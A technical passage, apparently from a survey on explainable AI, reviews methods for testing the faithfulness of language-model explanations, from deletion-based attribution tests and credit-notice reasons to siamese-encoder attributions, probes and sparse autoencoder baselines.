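The more a model already knows, the harder it is to interpret the effect of deleting a source from its prompt. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) measured how often six systems hedged their answers when researchers replaced a closely related paper in the supplied list. Hedging fell by 47 percentage points if the model did not remember the paper but by only 14 if it did, so a deleted source can still influence the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) looked for a related effect by comparing real with fictitious documents. Its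 nine models seemed somewhat more willing to answer without sufficient evidence when the documents were about real things, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Models may also fail to detect that anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models did poorly at identifying what was left out of a text, and did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. Deleting a clause without marking the gap may therefore give a different result from deleting it and marking the gap.

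### Whether faithfulness has a single definition

"What the output depended on" can mean several things. Sun found that training a model to do better on one test of its written reasoning did not reliably improve its results on others, and concluded that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness. A sceptic could say that "faithfulness" then means whatever a given test measures, and that a company can pick the test its explanations pass.

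Jacovi and Goldberg themselves call the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They list eight things that highlighting a passage might mean about a decision, six of which a reader could reasonably have in mind. If the claims pipeline highlights "a pipe under the kitchen sink burst", this could mean that the passage supports the label, that it would have been enough on its own, that it contains everything that influenced the model, or that the system selected it before choosing the label. Some of these may be true and others false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation has to describe the causes correctly and work the way its readers assume it does.

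Shanklin and colleagues answer the sceptic along similar lines. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, which can be judged only against a definite claim. An attribution or a highlighted passage does not specify what it claims, so different tests check different claims. Once the purpose of the explanation settles what it claims, there is a right answer about whether it is faithful.

They test this on the American notices of "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. For example, an applicant's missed payments might add 3 to the risk score and many recent credit inquiries 2.5, while a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add another 4, but only in combination. The method assigns 2 to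 each factor in that combination, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries.

That notice is faithful if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. It is unfaithful if the phrase means the factors whose correction would help the applicant most, because correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove the full 4 points. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no cause to check it. The second meaning has a flaw too, because when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason.

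The law settles some of this. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified. One of the regulator's own examples makes that comparison, while the bank's illustration used a much stronger profile. They find good arguments on both sides about how to treat combined effects, and no rule that decides between them. They therefore answer only part of the sceptic's objection. A company still has some freedom to choose, but it can no longer present the choice as a neutral measurement.

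Their argument also covers only tests that compare a model's output on the original input with its output on changed inputs. Madsen and colleagues go further and require the explained variable to be part of the model's computation. Suppose the insurer trains a separate model with named concepts to imitate the language model's labels, and the imitation correctly predicts how every edit to a letter changes the label. Its account of which edits matter would be accurate, but if it attributed a label to its own "sudden event" variable, that variable might not exist in the language model. A policyholder could rely on the imitation to learn what would have changed the decision, but an engineer could not rely on it to repair the language model, because there might be no such variable to repair.

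## Testing an explanation by removing parts of the input

If the word "burst" in the policyholder's letter led to the label "escape of water", removing it should make the model less confident in that label. Most tests of attributions and rationales rely on this idea. They are easy to run because they need only the model's outputs. But removing words also makes the letter odd, and it can be hard to tell whether the output changed because of the lost evidence or the oddness.

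### Gradient, occlusion and Shapley attributions

Gradient attributions use derivatives. The model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that vector changed slightly. The gradient contains one rate for every number in the vector, so the engineer has to condense these into one score per token, for example by taking the gradient's length. Gradients take little compute, because one forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all tokens. But as Madsen and colleagues point out, people usually want to know what would happen without the word. The effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of removing the word only if the model responds almost linearly between the two inputs. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradients at many points between the real input and a baseline, a reference input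 that stands for missing information.

Occlusion removes the word and runs the model again. The score of word i is

αᵢ = s(x) − s(x∖i),

where s(x) is the model's score for the output on the original text x, and x∖i is the text with word i deleted or replaced. Suppose the full letter gives "escape of water" a probability of 0.90. Without "burst" the probability is 0.65, without "pipe" 0.70, and without both 0.35. Occlusion then gives "burst" a score of 0.25 and "pipe" 0.20. These add up to 0.45, although removing both words lowers the probability by 0.55. Each word can partly stand in for the other, so removing them one at a time understates their joint effect.

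Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole 0.55 between the two words. Starting from the text without either word, the method adds the words one by one, records how much each raises the probability, and averages over all possible orders. "Burst" adds 0.35 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so it gets 0.30. "Pipe" adds 0.30 or 0.20 and gets 0.25. The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the text. The letter's 19 words form 524,288 subsets, so programs such as Kernel SHAP estimate the values from a sample. The same averaging can divide credit for an output among several models in a chain.

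### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

The standard measures for rationales come from ERASER, a benchmark from 2020. For a rationale R they are

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x∖R)

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(xᴿ),

where s is the probability of the original label, x∖R is the text without the rationale, and xᴿ is the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the tester deletes the rationale, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the fall when she deletes everything else, so, despite the name, a lower value is better. The two can favour different rationales:

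| | Rationale A: "pipe", "burst" | Rationale B: "burst", "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the full letter | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the rationale | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Probability with the rationale alone | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A scores better on comprehensiveness and B on sufficiency, and both results are correct. An engineer should prefer A for finding the words the model needed, but B is slightly better for finding a short extract that would have produced nearly the same output by itself.

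Small changes to the measures can also change how rationales compare. Sun counts only whether the label changes. If there are two possible labels and the model picks the more probable one, deleting A changes the label and deleting B does not. Either rationale alone preserves the label, so B loses its advantage on sufficiency. Longer rationales also tend to do better on both measures, so testers fix the length or average over several lengths, as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) does for language models. Chrysostomou, in *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, says the right length is an open problem. He adds that no attribution method is best across all models and tasks, or even across examples from the same dataset.

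Infidelity tests the scores themselves and not only the selection of top words:

INFD(φ) = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

Here φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a random change to the input. The product φ · I is the effect the scores predict, and E is the average over many draws of I. An infidelity of zero means the predictions are perfect.

If the tester deletes either "burst" or "pipe" alone, the occlusion scores have an infidelity of zero, because each score is exactly the effect of deleting that word. The Shapley values are off by 0.05 each time, so their infidelity is 0.0025. If the tester always deletes both words together, the Shapley values predict the fall of 0.55 exactly, while the occlusion scores are off by 0.10 and have an infidelity of 0.01. Which method has the lower infidelity therefore depends on which deletions the tester chooses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*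 (2026) warns of a similar problem with checking whether the scores add up to the total change in the output, since some methods guarantee that sum and so pass trivially.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three measures can conflict even for a well-behaved model. Their example has four features and a full score of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the score. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An attribution with these four values has an infidelity of zero, yet it ranks last of three candidates on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Removing its top two features together lowers the score by 14, but removing the other two lowers it by 19, because each can stand in for the other when only one is removed. Such redundancy is common in text, since people often say the same thing twice.

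Conflicts like this also occur outside constructed examples. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which the explanations that required the fewest deletions to change the model's decision could have the worst sufficiency.

### How deletion can mislead

Deleting rationale A leaves "While we were away last weekend a under the kitchen sink, and the water ruined the floor." This input is out of distribution, so the broken grammar may account for part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.35.

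Sufficiency has a bigger problem, because the tester deletes 17 of the 19 words. If the model predicts "escape of water" whenever it gets almost no text, nearly any rationale will look sufficient. If it predicts another label in those cases, even a good rationale may look insufficient.

Many testers replace words instead of deleting them, which keeps the length of the text stable (*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, 2026). But they then have to choose a replacement, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice, for instance on whether the tester adds noise or fills the gap with plausible content. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) work with medical images and treat removal tests as complementary evidence of what a model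 relies on, not as a definitive measure of an explanation's quality.

### Retraining and masking

One remedy is a procedure called ROAR. The tester removes from the training examples the features that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. Gaps are normal for the new model, but it may have learned to use evidence that the old one ignored. If the old model relied on "burst" and the tester removes that word from every letter, the new model may learn to rely on "water" and do just as well. ROAR also evaluates a method across a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether one policyholder's explanation is faithful. An insurer that uses a frozen model from a supplier may not be able to run ROAR.

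Training with masks prepares a model for occlusion. Madsen and colleagues train their model, Steerling-8B, by replacing a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a special mask token that the model has to fill in. As with BERT's blanks, the mask has already appeared in training when a tester uses it to hide part of the input. Madsen used the same idea in fine-tuning in 2024, so it can also be applied to some existing models.

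Even a familiar mask can give a misleading result, though. A model trained to fill gaps may predict "burst" from the mentions of the pipe and the ruined floor. Masking the word would then barely change the label, even if the model relied on the word when it was present.

F-Fidelity fine-tunes a trained model on altered inputs just before the test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that this tests how the model would behave if it could handle such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how the deployed model behaves. Fine-tuning also takes hours for each setting.

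### Comparison with random rationales

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and compare each rationale with randomly chosen words. If deleting any two words from the letter lowers the probability by about 0.30, then Rationale B's comprehensiveness of 0.30 is no evidence that its words mattered more than others. Deleting random words damages the text in a similar way, so the comparison accounts for much of the effect of broken grammar. Sun also includes a random baseline of matching size.

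In the ICE procedure, the tester keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and alters the rest. She then calculates how much of the model's support for the label survives:

(s(xᴿ) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅)),

where s(∅) is the probability of the label when the text is empty. She repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size, and the share that the rationale beats is its win rate. Random scores would give about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call a method faithful above 60% and "anti-faithful" below 50%.

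They alter the tokens outside the rationale in two ways. Deletion removes them, and infill replaces them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that hint at a label. In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion lowers the probability to 0.72, which keeps 79% of the increase over the empty text, and the rationale has a win rate of 92%. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an" and lowers the probability to 0.61, which keeps 39% of the increase, and the win rate falls to 68%.

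Basu and Chakraborty's main experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics, and e-SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They tested attributions from attention weights and from gradients on 500 examples per dataset, which makes 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method.

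With deletion, the attributions did worse than random in 18 of the 56 settings, and 14 of those 18 involved gradients. In one example, the gradient attribution for Llama 3.1 highlighted "a" but not "gorgeous" and did worse than every random selection. "Anti-faithful" is too strong a word for many of these results, because nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and only two were below 40%. A method that assigned scores at random would also fall below 50% about half the time. It is safer to conclude that many of the attributions were hardly better than chance, since 26 of the 56 settings had a win rate of 55% or less. Gradients for Llama 3.1 reached 97.2% on e-SNLI, however, so these results don't justify dismissing gradients altogether.

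On short texts, switching from deletion to infill usually changed the win rate little, by a median of 1.7 percentage points, but it sometimes changed it much more. The win rate for attention attributions on e-SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6% with Llama 3.2 but stayed at about 77% with Qwen 2.5. On long reviews, infill mostly gave higher win rates, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text does more damage than replacing it. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, the switch moved the result across the 55% mark. Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing with both alterations and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

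They also compared faithfulness with human judgement using e-SNLI, where people marked the important words. For three models, the overlap between the attribution and the marked words had almost no correlation with the win rate (less than 0.04 in either direction), though the samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation of up to about 0.14. Still, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that agreement with human experts does not measure faithfulness.

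A win rate also depends on the prompt and the length of the rationale. When Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 a more minimal prompt for short reviews, the win rate of its attention attributions fell from 72.7% to 43.4%. On German texts, the win rate of GPT-2's attention attributions rose from 47.2% to 66.6% as the rationale grew from 10% to 50% of the tokens. An insurer would have to test its own model with its own prompt and rationale length.

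Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT on five datasets and counted the examples in which a rationale was significantly better than random. On long reviews, rationales from gradients met this criterion in 57.4% of examples and those from attention in 33.2%. On short reviews, only rationales from LIME met it, in 11.4% of examples. On the other three datasets, no method's rationales met it in any example.

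These zeros may make the results look worse than they are. The BERT tests used 100 random selections, so the smallest possible p-value for one example is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 examples at once, that value counts as significant only if at least 50 examples reach it. The reported result could therefore be zero even if the rationale beat every random selection in as many as 49 examples.

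### Trained and untrained models

An older kind of test changes the model rather than the text. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) built classifiers by adding new layers to BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, then compared each classifier's attributions with those of two variants. The "twin" was trained the same way but started from different random weights in the added layers, and its predictions matched the original's for the vast majority of texts. The "untrained" version kept the original's encoder but had random weights in the added layers.

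One would expect a classifier to share more important words with its twin than with the untrained version. The researchers took the top 25% of tokens from each model and calculated the overlap, meaning the tokens in both selections as a percentage of those in either. The averages over four encoders and four datasets were:

| Attribution method | Overlap with the twin | Overlap with the untrained version |
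|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Only Kernel SHAP gave the expected result by a wide margin. Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, so the limited overlap with the twin does not prove that the attributions are unfaithful. The high overlap with the untrained version is more worrying. Both models have the same encoder, so simple gradients may mainly reflect which words the encoder responds to, whatever the task. An engineer explaining a classifier built on a frozen encoder could then mistake the encoder's general response to certain words for the reason behind a particular label.

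The researchers also removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. For BERT on short film reviews, this took 22% of the tokens with Kernel SHAP, 50% with simple gradients and 61% in random order. But every method also beat random order on the untrained version. A method can therefore beat random words, as in ICE, without revealing anything the model learned from its training on the task. This is not necessarily a fault, because an untrained classifier's output also depends on some words more than others.

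*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied this kind of check to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Altering the stop with the highest score changed the decision more often in trained networks than in random ones, about 1.7 times as often for one type of encoder and at least 3.5 times as often for others. Three attribution methods were almost equally faithful by this measure but highlighted different kinds of information. Even with a reliable test, an engineer may therefore have several different explanations of the same decision.

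### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues offer a framework for comparing tests that hold the model fixed and change its input. Every such test, they argue, combines three choices. The tester chooses which changed inputs to compare with the original, an assessment rule for what counts as a good response, and an aggregation rule for turning the assessments into one number. In symbols,

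Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)],

where e is the explanation, ω is a comparison, ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation rule. They rewrite eight published tests in this form, including these four:

| Test | Changed inputs | Good response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | A large fall in the score | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall in the score | None needed, as there is one comparison |
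| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | A fall close to the predicted one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features with baseline values | Larger falls for groups with larger total scores | Correlation |

In this framework, rationales A and B conflict because they involve different claims about the words, not because of a measurement error. Averaging comprehensiveness over several rationale lengths changes only the first column of choices, because the tester still looks for a large fall in the model's predicted probability. The framework does not cover ROAR, which retrains the model.

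Testing explanations of language models that write text requires further decisions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that the tester must change the parts of the input that the explanation covers and score the same output that it explains. In the claims pipeline, to test an attribution for the label, she would recompute the label's probability and ignore changes in the wording of the reason. She must also decide whether to hold the model's earlier words fixed while scoring later ones. To test a citation, she would remove a retrieved clause instead of words from the letter.

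### Choosing a test for credit notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the Wells Fargo researchers' method of choosing reasons for credit notices. The method assigns each factor a share, which is its Shapley value, and names the factors with the largest shares. This is equivalent to a test of faithfulness in which the tester replaces groups of the applicant's factors with those of the approved reference profile and records how far the risk score falls. She then correlates the falls with the fraction of the notice's named factors that each group contains. With four factors, each group of one or three has twice the weight of each pair in the correlation. The notice with the highest correlation is always one that the method would select.

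In the earlier example, missed payments add 3 to the risk score, inquiries 2.5, and a short history and heavy use 4 in combination. Applying three different tests to possible notices with two reasons gives these results:

| Factors in the notice | Correlation in the bank's test | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects both | Average fall if she corrects only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 0.69 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
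| Missed payments, short history | 0.60 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Short history, heavy use | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |

A different notice scores best on each test, although all three tests use the same model, applicant and reference. Naming heavy use instead of short history in the middle row would give the same figures. The fall after correcting both factors is the notice's comprehensiveness. A lender that reports only one column could present any of the three notices as the most faithful.

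The argument for using an applicant who barely qualified as the reference is based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purposes. This choice can change the main reason given for a rejection. Suppose each missed payment adds 1 to the risk score and every ten percentage points of credit use add 0.5. A rejected applicant has missed four payments and uses 90% of her credit. Compared with a strong applicant who has no missed payments and 30% use, her missed payments add 4 points and her credit use adds 3. Compared with someone who barely qualified with three missed payments and 50% use, they add 1 and 2. The main reason is then credit use, where she fell furthest short of approval.

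The rules do not require this reference. One of the regulator's examples uses the average of all applicants instead, and lenders may use other methods. The bank's procedure would also work with a reference near the threshold.

The setting is less useful for deciding how to treat combined effects. A lender does not have to state how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice contains no amounts. The duty to name the principal reasons does not determine how to divide the 4 points that the short history and heavy use add together. Dividing them between the two factors avoids counting the same effect twice, but it can leave out the factors most worth correcting, as described above.

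Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of assessment and aggregation rules for this case to future work. In the meantime, they want anyone who reports a faithfulness test to state and justify all three choices, so that others can challenge the reasoning as well as the result.

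## Interpreting the vectors a pre-trained model produces

The embedding model at the start of the claims pipeline outputs 768 numbers that a reader can't interpret, and the retriever uses them to compute one similarity score per clause. An engineer who wants to know why clause 12 reached the language model has to explain that score. She can use a probe, a sparse autoencoder or, more recently, a model that describes vectors in sentences to find out what a vector contains, whether it comes from the embedding model or from inside the language model.

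### Why similarity depends on pairs of words

Suppose an embedding model represented a text by adding up one fixed vector per word. The dot product of two texts' vectors would then be the sum of the dot products for all pairs of words, one from each text. The table gives invented pair scores from two such models for "pipe" and "burst" in the letter and "pipes" and "sudden" in clause 12.

| Word in the letter | Model 1, with "pipes" | Model 1, with "sudden" | Model 2, with "pipes" | Model 2, with "sudden" |
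|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pipe" | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "burst" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both models give a similarity of 0.8. Deleting "burst" lowers it by 0.4 in each model, deleting "sudden" lowers it by 0.3, and the other two words also get the same scores in both, so occlusion cannot tell the models apart. But "burst" gets most of its effect from "sudden" in Model 1 and from "pipes" in Model 2. In Model 2, "burst" would therefore also raise the score of clause 17, which excludes slow leaks from pipes. The four word scores add up to 1.6, twice the similarity, because each pair is counted once for each of its two words.

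Real encoders mix information between words at every layer, so the engineer needs a method that works backwards through the whole network and still produces pairs.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to models that embed two texts with the same encoder and compare the results. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here showing how each number in the embedding responds to each number in the input. For inputs a and b with reference inputs r and q, the score of a pair is

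Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ · (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ · (b − q)ⱼ,

where Jₐ is the average Jacobian along the straight line from r to a, and J_b is the same for q and b. Each token consists of many numbers, so the method adds up their scores to get one score per pair of tokens.

Without the averaging, the attribution can differ from the similarity. Suppose an encoder squares a single number, with a = 2, b = 3 and both references at zero. The similarity is 2² × 3² = 36. The derivative of the square rises from 0 to 4 on the way to a and from 0 to 6 on the way to b, so the averages are 2 and 3, and the attribution is 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36. Using the derivatives at the inputs instead would give 2 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 144.

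The scores add up to the similarity only if a reference input has zero similarity to every text. Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, as the reference. They subtract its embedding from every embedding, including its own, so the reference becomes the zero vector. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, which has no direction, so they use the dot product instead. Both steps change the model, which then needs fine-tuning. Their best adjusted model reached a rank correlation of 0.859 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.876 for its standard version. The correlation for a model built on RoBERTa dropped further, from 0.861 to 0.777.

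The researchers tested the attributions by comparing their sum with the model's score. For the model that judged similarity best, the attributions to the vectors at layer 9 were off by about 0.005 after 50 steps along the line. At layer 7 it took 1,000 steps to reduce the error to about 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500. The researchers therefore could not accurately trace this model's scores to the words themselves. They could do so for the RoBERTa model, with an error of about 0.01.

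If the attributions add up to the prediction, the numerical approximation worked, but the attributions may not describe what mattered. Möller and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling them faithful because they provably have the correct sum. The two models in the table above both reach 0.8 with different pairs, and a different reference input could also divide the same score differently.

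Their results also show that a short list of matching words can be misleading. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Bringing it below 5 points required at least 78% of the token pairs. Many token pairs had negative scores (38% at layer 11), so a few strong matches can add up to more than the total score, which also includes the mismatches.

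The exact method requires adjusting the embedding model, so an insurer with a frozen model would get an explanation of the adjusted model, not the one that processed the letter. An approximate version works on unmodified models, and Opitz and colleagues report that its results correlate sufficiently with those of the exact method.

### BiLRP and a task with known answers

BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from an output and passes "relevance" back through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and received inputs of 2 and 1 from two units below, those units get 0.4 and 0.2. BiLRP does this separately for every number in the embedding and for both texts. The score for token i in one text and token j in the other is

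Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢ(m) · Rⱼ(m),

where Rᵢ(m) is the relevance of token i for the m-th number. An embedding of 768 numbers requires 1,536 backward passes per pair of texts.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted the method to language models by treating attention weights and some scaling factors as constants in the backward pass. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences share, a task in which only pairs of identical nouns should contribute to the score. On new sentences, the fine-tuned model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts.

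Explanations from BiLRP had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the true pattern of pairs. Comparing the token embeddings directly gave 0.67, mostly because it matched identical words of every kind. A method that uses derivatives only at the actual inputs, like the calculation that gave 144 above, reached 0.62.

This is better evidence than agreement with human highlights, because the researchers trained the model to use these pairs. But they knew which pairs were right for the task, and the model could have produced good counts partly by another method. Matching identical nouns is also easier to trace than matching "burst" with "sudden".

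In a second test, on ordinary sentence pairs, Vasileiou and Eberle started with little of a sentence, added its tokens in order of relevance, and measured how quickly its embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP did best across the models and datasets. However, they ranked the tokens by adding up each token's pair scores, so the test checks which words matter, not which pairs, and would again fail to distinguish the two models in the table above.

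### Explaining what the retriever returned

Clause 17 reached the language model because it scored higher than the third-placed clause, so its high score alone does not explain why the retriever returned it. Suppose the theft clause came third, with 0.44 against 0.78 for clause 17. Suppose also that, when the pair scores are summed for each word in the letter, "pipe" contributes 0.32 to clause 17 and 0.02 to the theft clause, "burst" contributes 0.12 and 0.08, and the other words contribute equally to both. "Pipe" then accounts for 0.30 of the 0.34 difference.

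Some retrievers avoid the need to trace the score back. ColBERT keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the similarity scores of these matches. The list of matches therefore shows exactly how the score is computed. But Opitz and colleagues caution that each vector already includes information from its context. The vector for "pipe" may carry information from "burst", so a match between two vectors is not necessarily a match between the two words.

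They conclude that none of these methods is guaranteed to be faithful and that engineers should treat each as a separate piece of evidence. Several kinds of evidence indicate that similarity models take too little account of negation. In a test they cite, researchers had retrieval models rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most of the models did about as well as random ranking or worse. This matters for insurance policies, where a "not" can turn a clause that grants cover into one that withdraws it.

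### What a probe can establish

Pair scores explain a comparison, but an auditor may want to know what a single vector contains. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states. To check whether embeddings of letters contain the writer's age, she collects 1,000 letters from policyholders whose ages she knows and records the frozen model's vector h for each. On 800 of them she trains a linear probe,

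p = σ(w · h + b),

where p is the probability that the writer is over 60, w and b are the numbers that training sets, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. She then tests it on the other 200 letters. If it gets 88% right, when always guessing the more common age group would get 60%, the vectors contain information about age.

Neither the embedding model nor any later stage takes part in this training, so the result does not show that the model uses the information, as Madsen and colleagues also note. A model can easily encode things it doesn't need, since word choice, spelling and subject matter all vary with age.

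High accuracy may overstate how clearly the vectors encode a property, because a powerful probe can memorise labels. Researchers use control tasks to check this. For example, a probe might predict from each word's vector whether the word is a noun. In the control task, researchers give each distinct word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Suppose a large probe gets 95% on nouns and 90% on the arbitrary labels, while a small one gets 93% and 65%. The small probe is better evidence that the vectors encode nouns, because its accuracy depends less on memorising. Control tasks still don't show whether the model uses the property.

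### Removing the property

Amnesic probing tests use by removing the property from the vector and letting the rest of the system run. The simplest version deletes the direction w that the probe found:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the letter's vector is h = (3, 4), and the probe predicts age from the first number, so w = (1, 0). Removing the w direction from h gives h′ = (0, 4). If a later stage calculates its score with weights (0, 2), the score is 8 before and after the removal. With weights (1, 2), it falls from 11 to 8. The probe's accuracy is the same with either set of weights, since it depends only on the vectors.

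Deleting one direction rarely removes all the information about a property. The researcher trains a new probe on what is left, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Each deletion damages the vector, so she compares the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. In the claims pipeline, she could remove age from the letter's embedding and check whether the retriever still returns clauses 12 and 17. She needs only the vectors for this, not the embedding model's weights.

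The result can still mislead in either direction. If older policyholders report slow leaks more often, deleting age also deletes some information about leaks, and the retrieved clauses may change for that reason. If the clauses don't change, the vector may still encode age non-linearly. As with deleted words, the edited vector may also be an out-of-distribution input for the next stage.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

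A probe can find only properties that somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find them without a list. They rest on the idea that a model represents more properties than its vectors have numbers, by giving each property a direction and using only a few at a time. An autoencoder therefore rewrites a vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a learned direction and each z says how strongly that direction is active. A feature is a direction together with its activity. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the activities from x, and another, the decoder, holds the directions. Training adjusts both to minimise

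‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some versions instead set a fixed number of active features.

The dictionaries of features are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the vectors that Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, produced from 500 million tokens of web text. Each vector at the layer they chose has 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time in their main comparison.

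Training does not label the features. To label one, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages in which it was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 other passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and predicted which ones activate it. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, which averaged 0.90 over 200 features.

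This score tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the feature affects the model's output, so it is evidence of semantic but not causal faithfulness. It is also a lenient test of meaning. Suppose a feature responds only to burst pipes and its label is "plumbing". The label fits all 50 active passages, and perhaps two of the 50 random ones mention plumbing, which gives a score of 0.98. A fairer test would include letters about slow leaks, which fit the label but don't activate the feature.

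Labels can also score well when there is little to explain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features were about as easy to label as those from trained models. This can happen because the input is still ordinary text, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. A high score is therefore not evidence that the label names something the model has learned.

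### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, chiefly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so the researchers built autoencoders that could not learn properly and compared them with normal ones. The first kept its random starting directions throughout training ("frozen decoder"). The second could change its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point ("soft-frozen decoder"). The third kept random weights in the part that decides when each feature is active ("frozen encoder"). The figures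 below are averages over three training runs for one common type of autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Concept classified from one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column is a probing test, in which a classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession, from the single most useful feature. Guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The last column tests interventions. The researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. On the labelling test, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 against 0.90.

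Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual measures cannot show that features are meaningful. The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong because the comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline is close on all of them. Across several layers and models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on the probing test and 20 of 30 on editing.

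The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can still learn a good deal in training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of matching a given true feature exactly. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.02.

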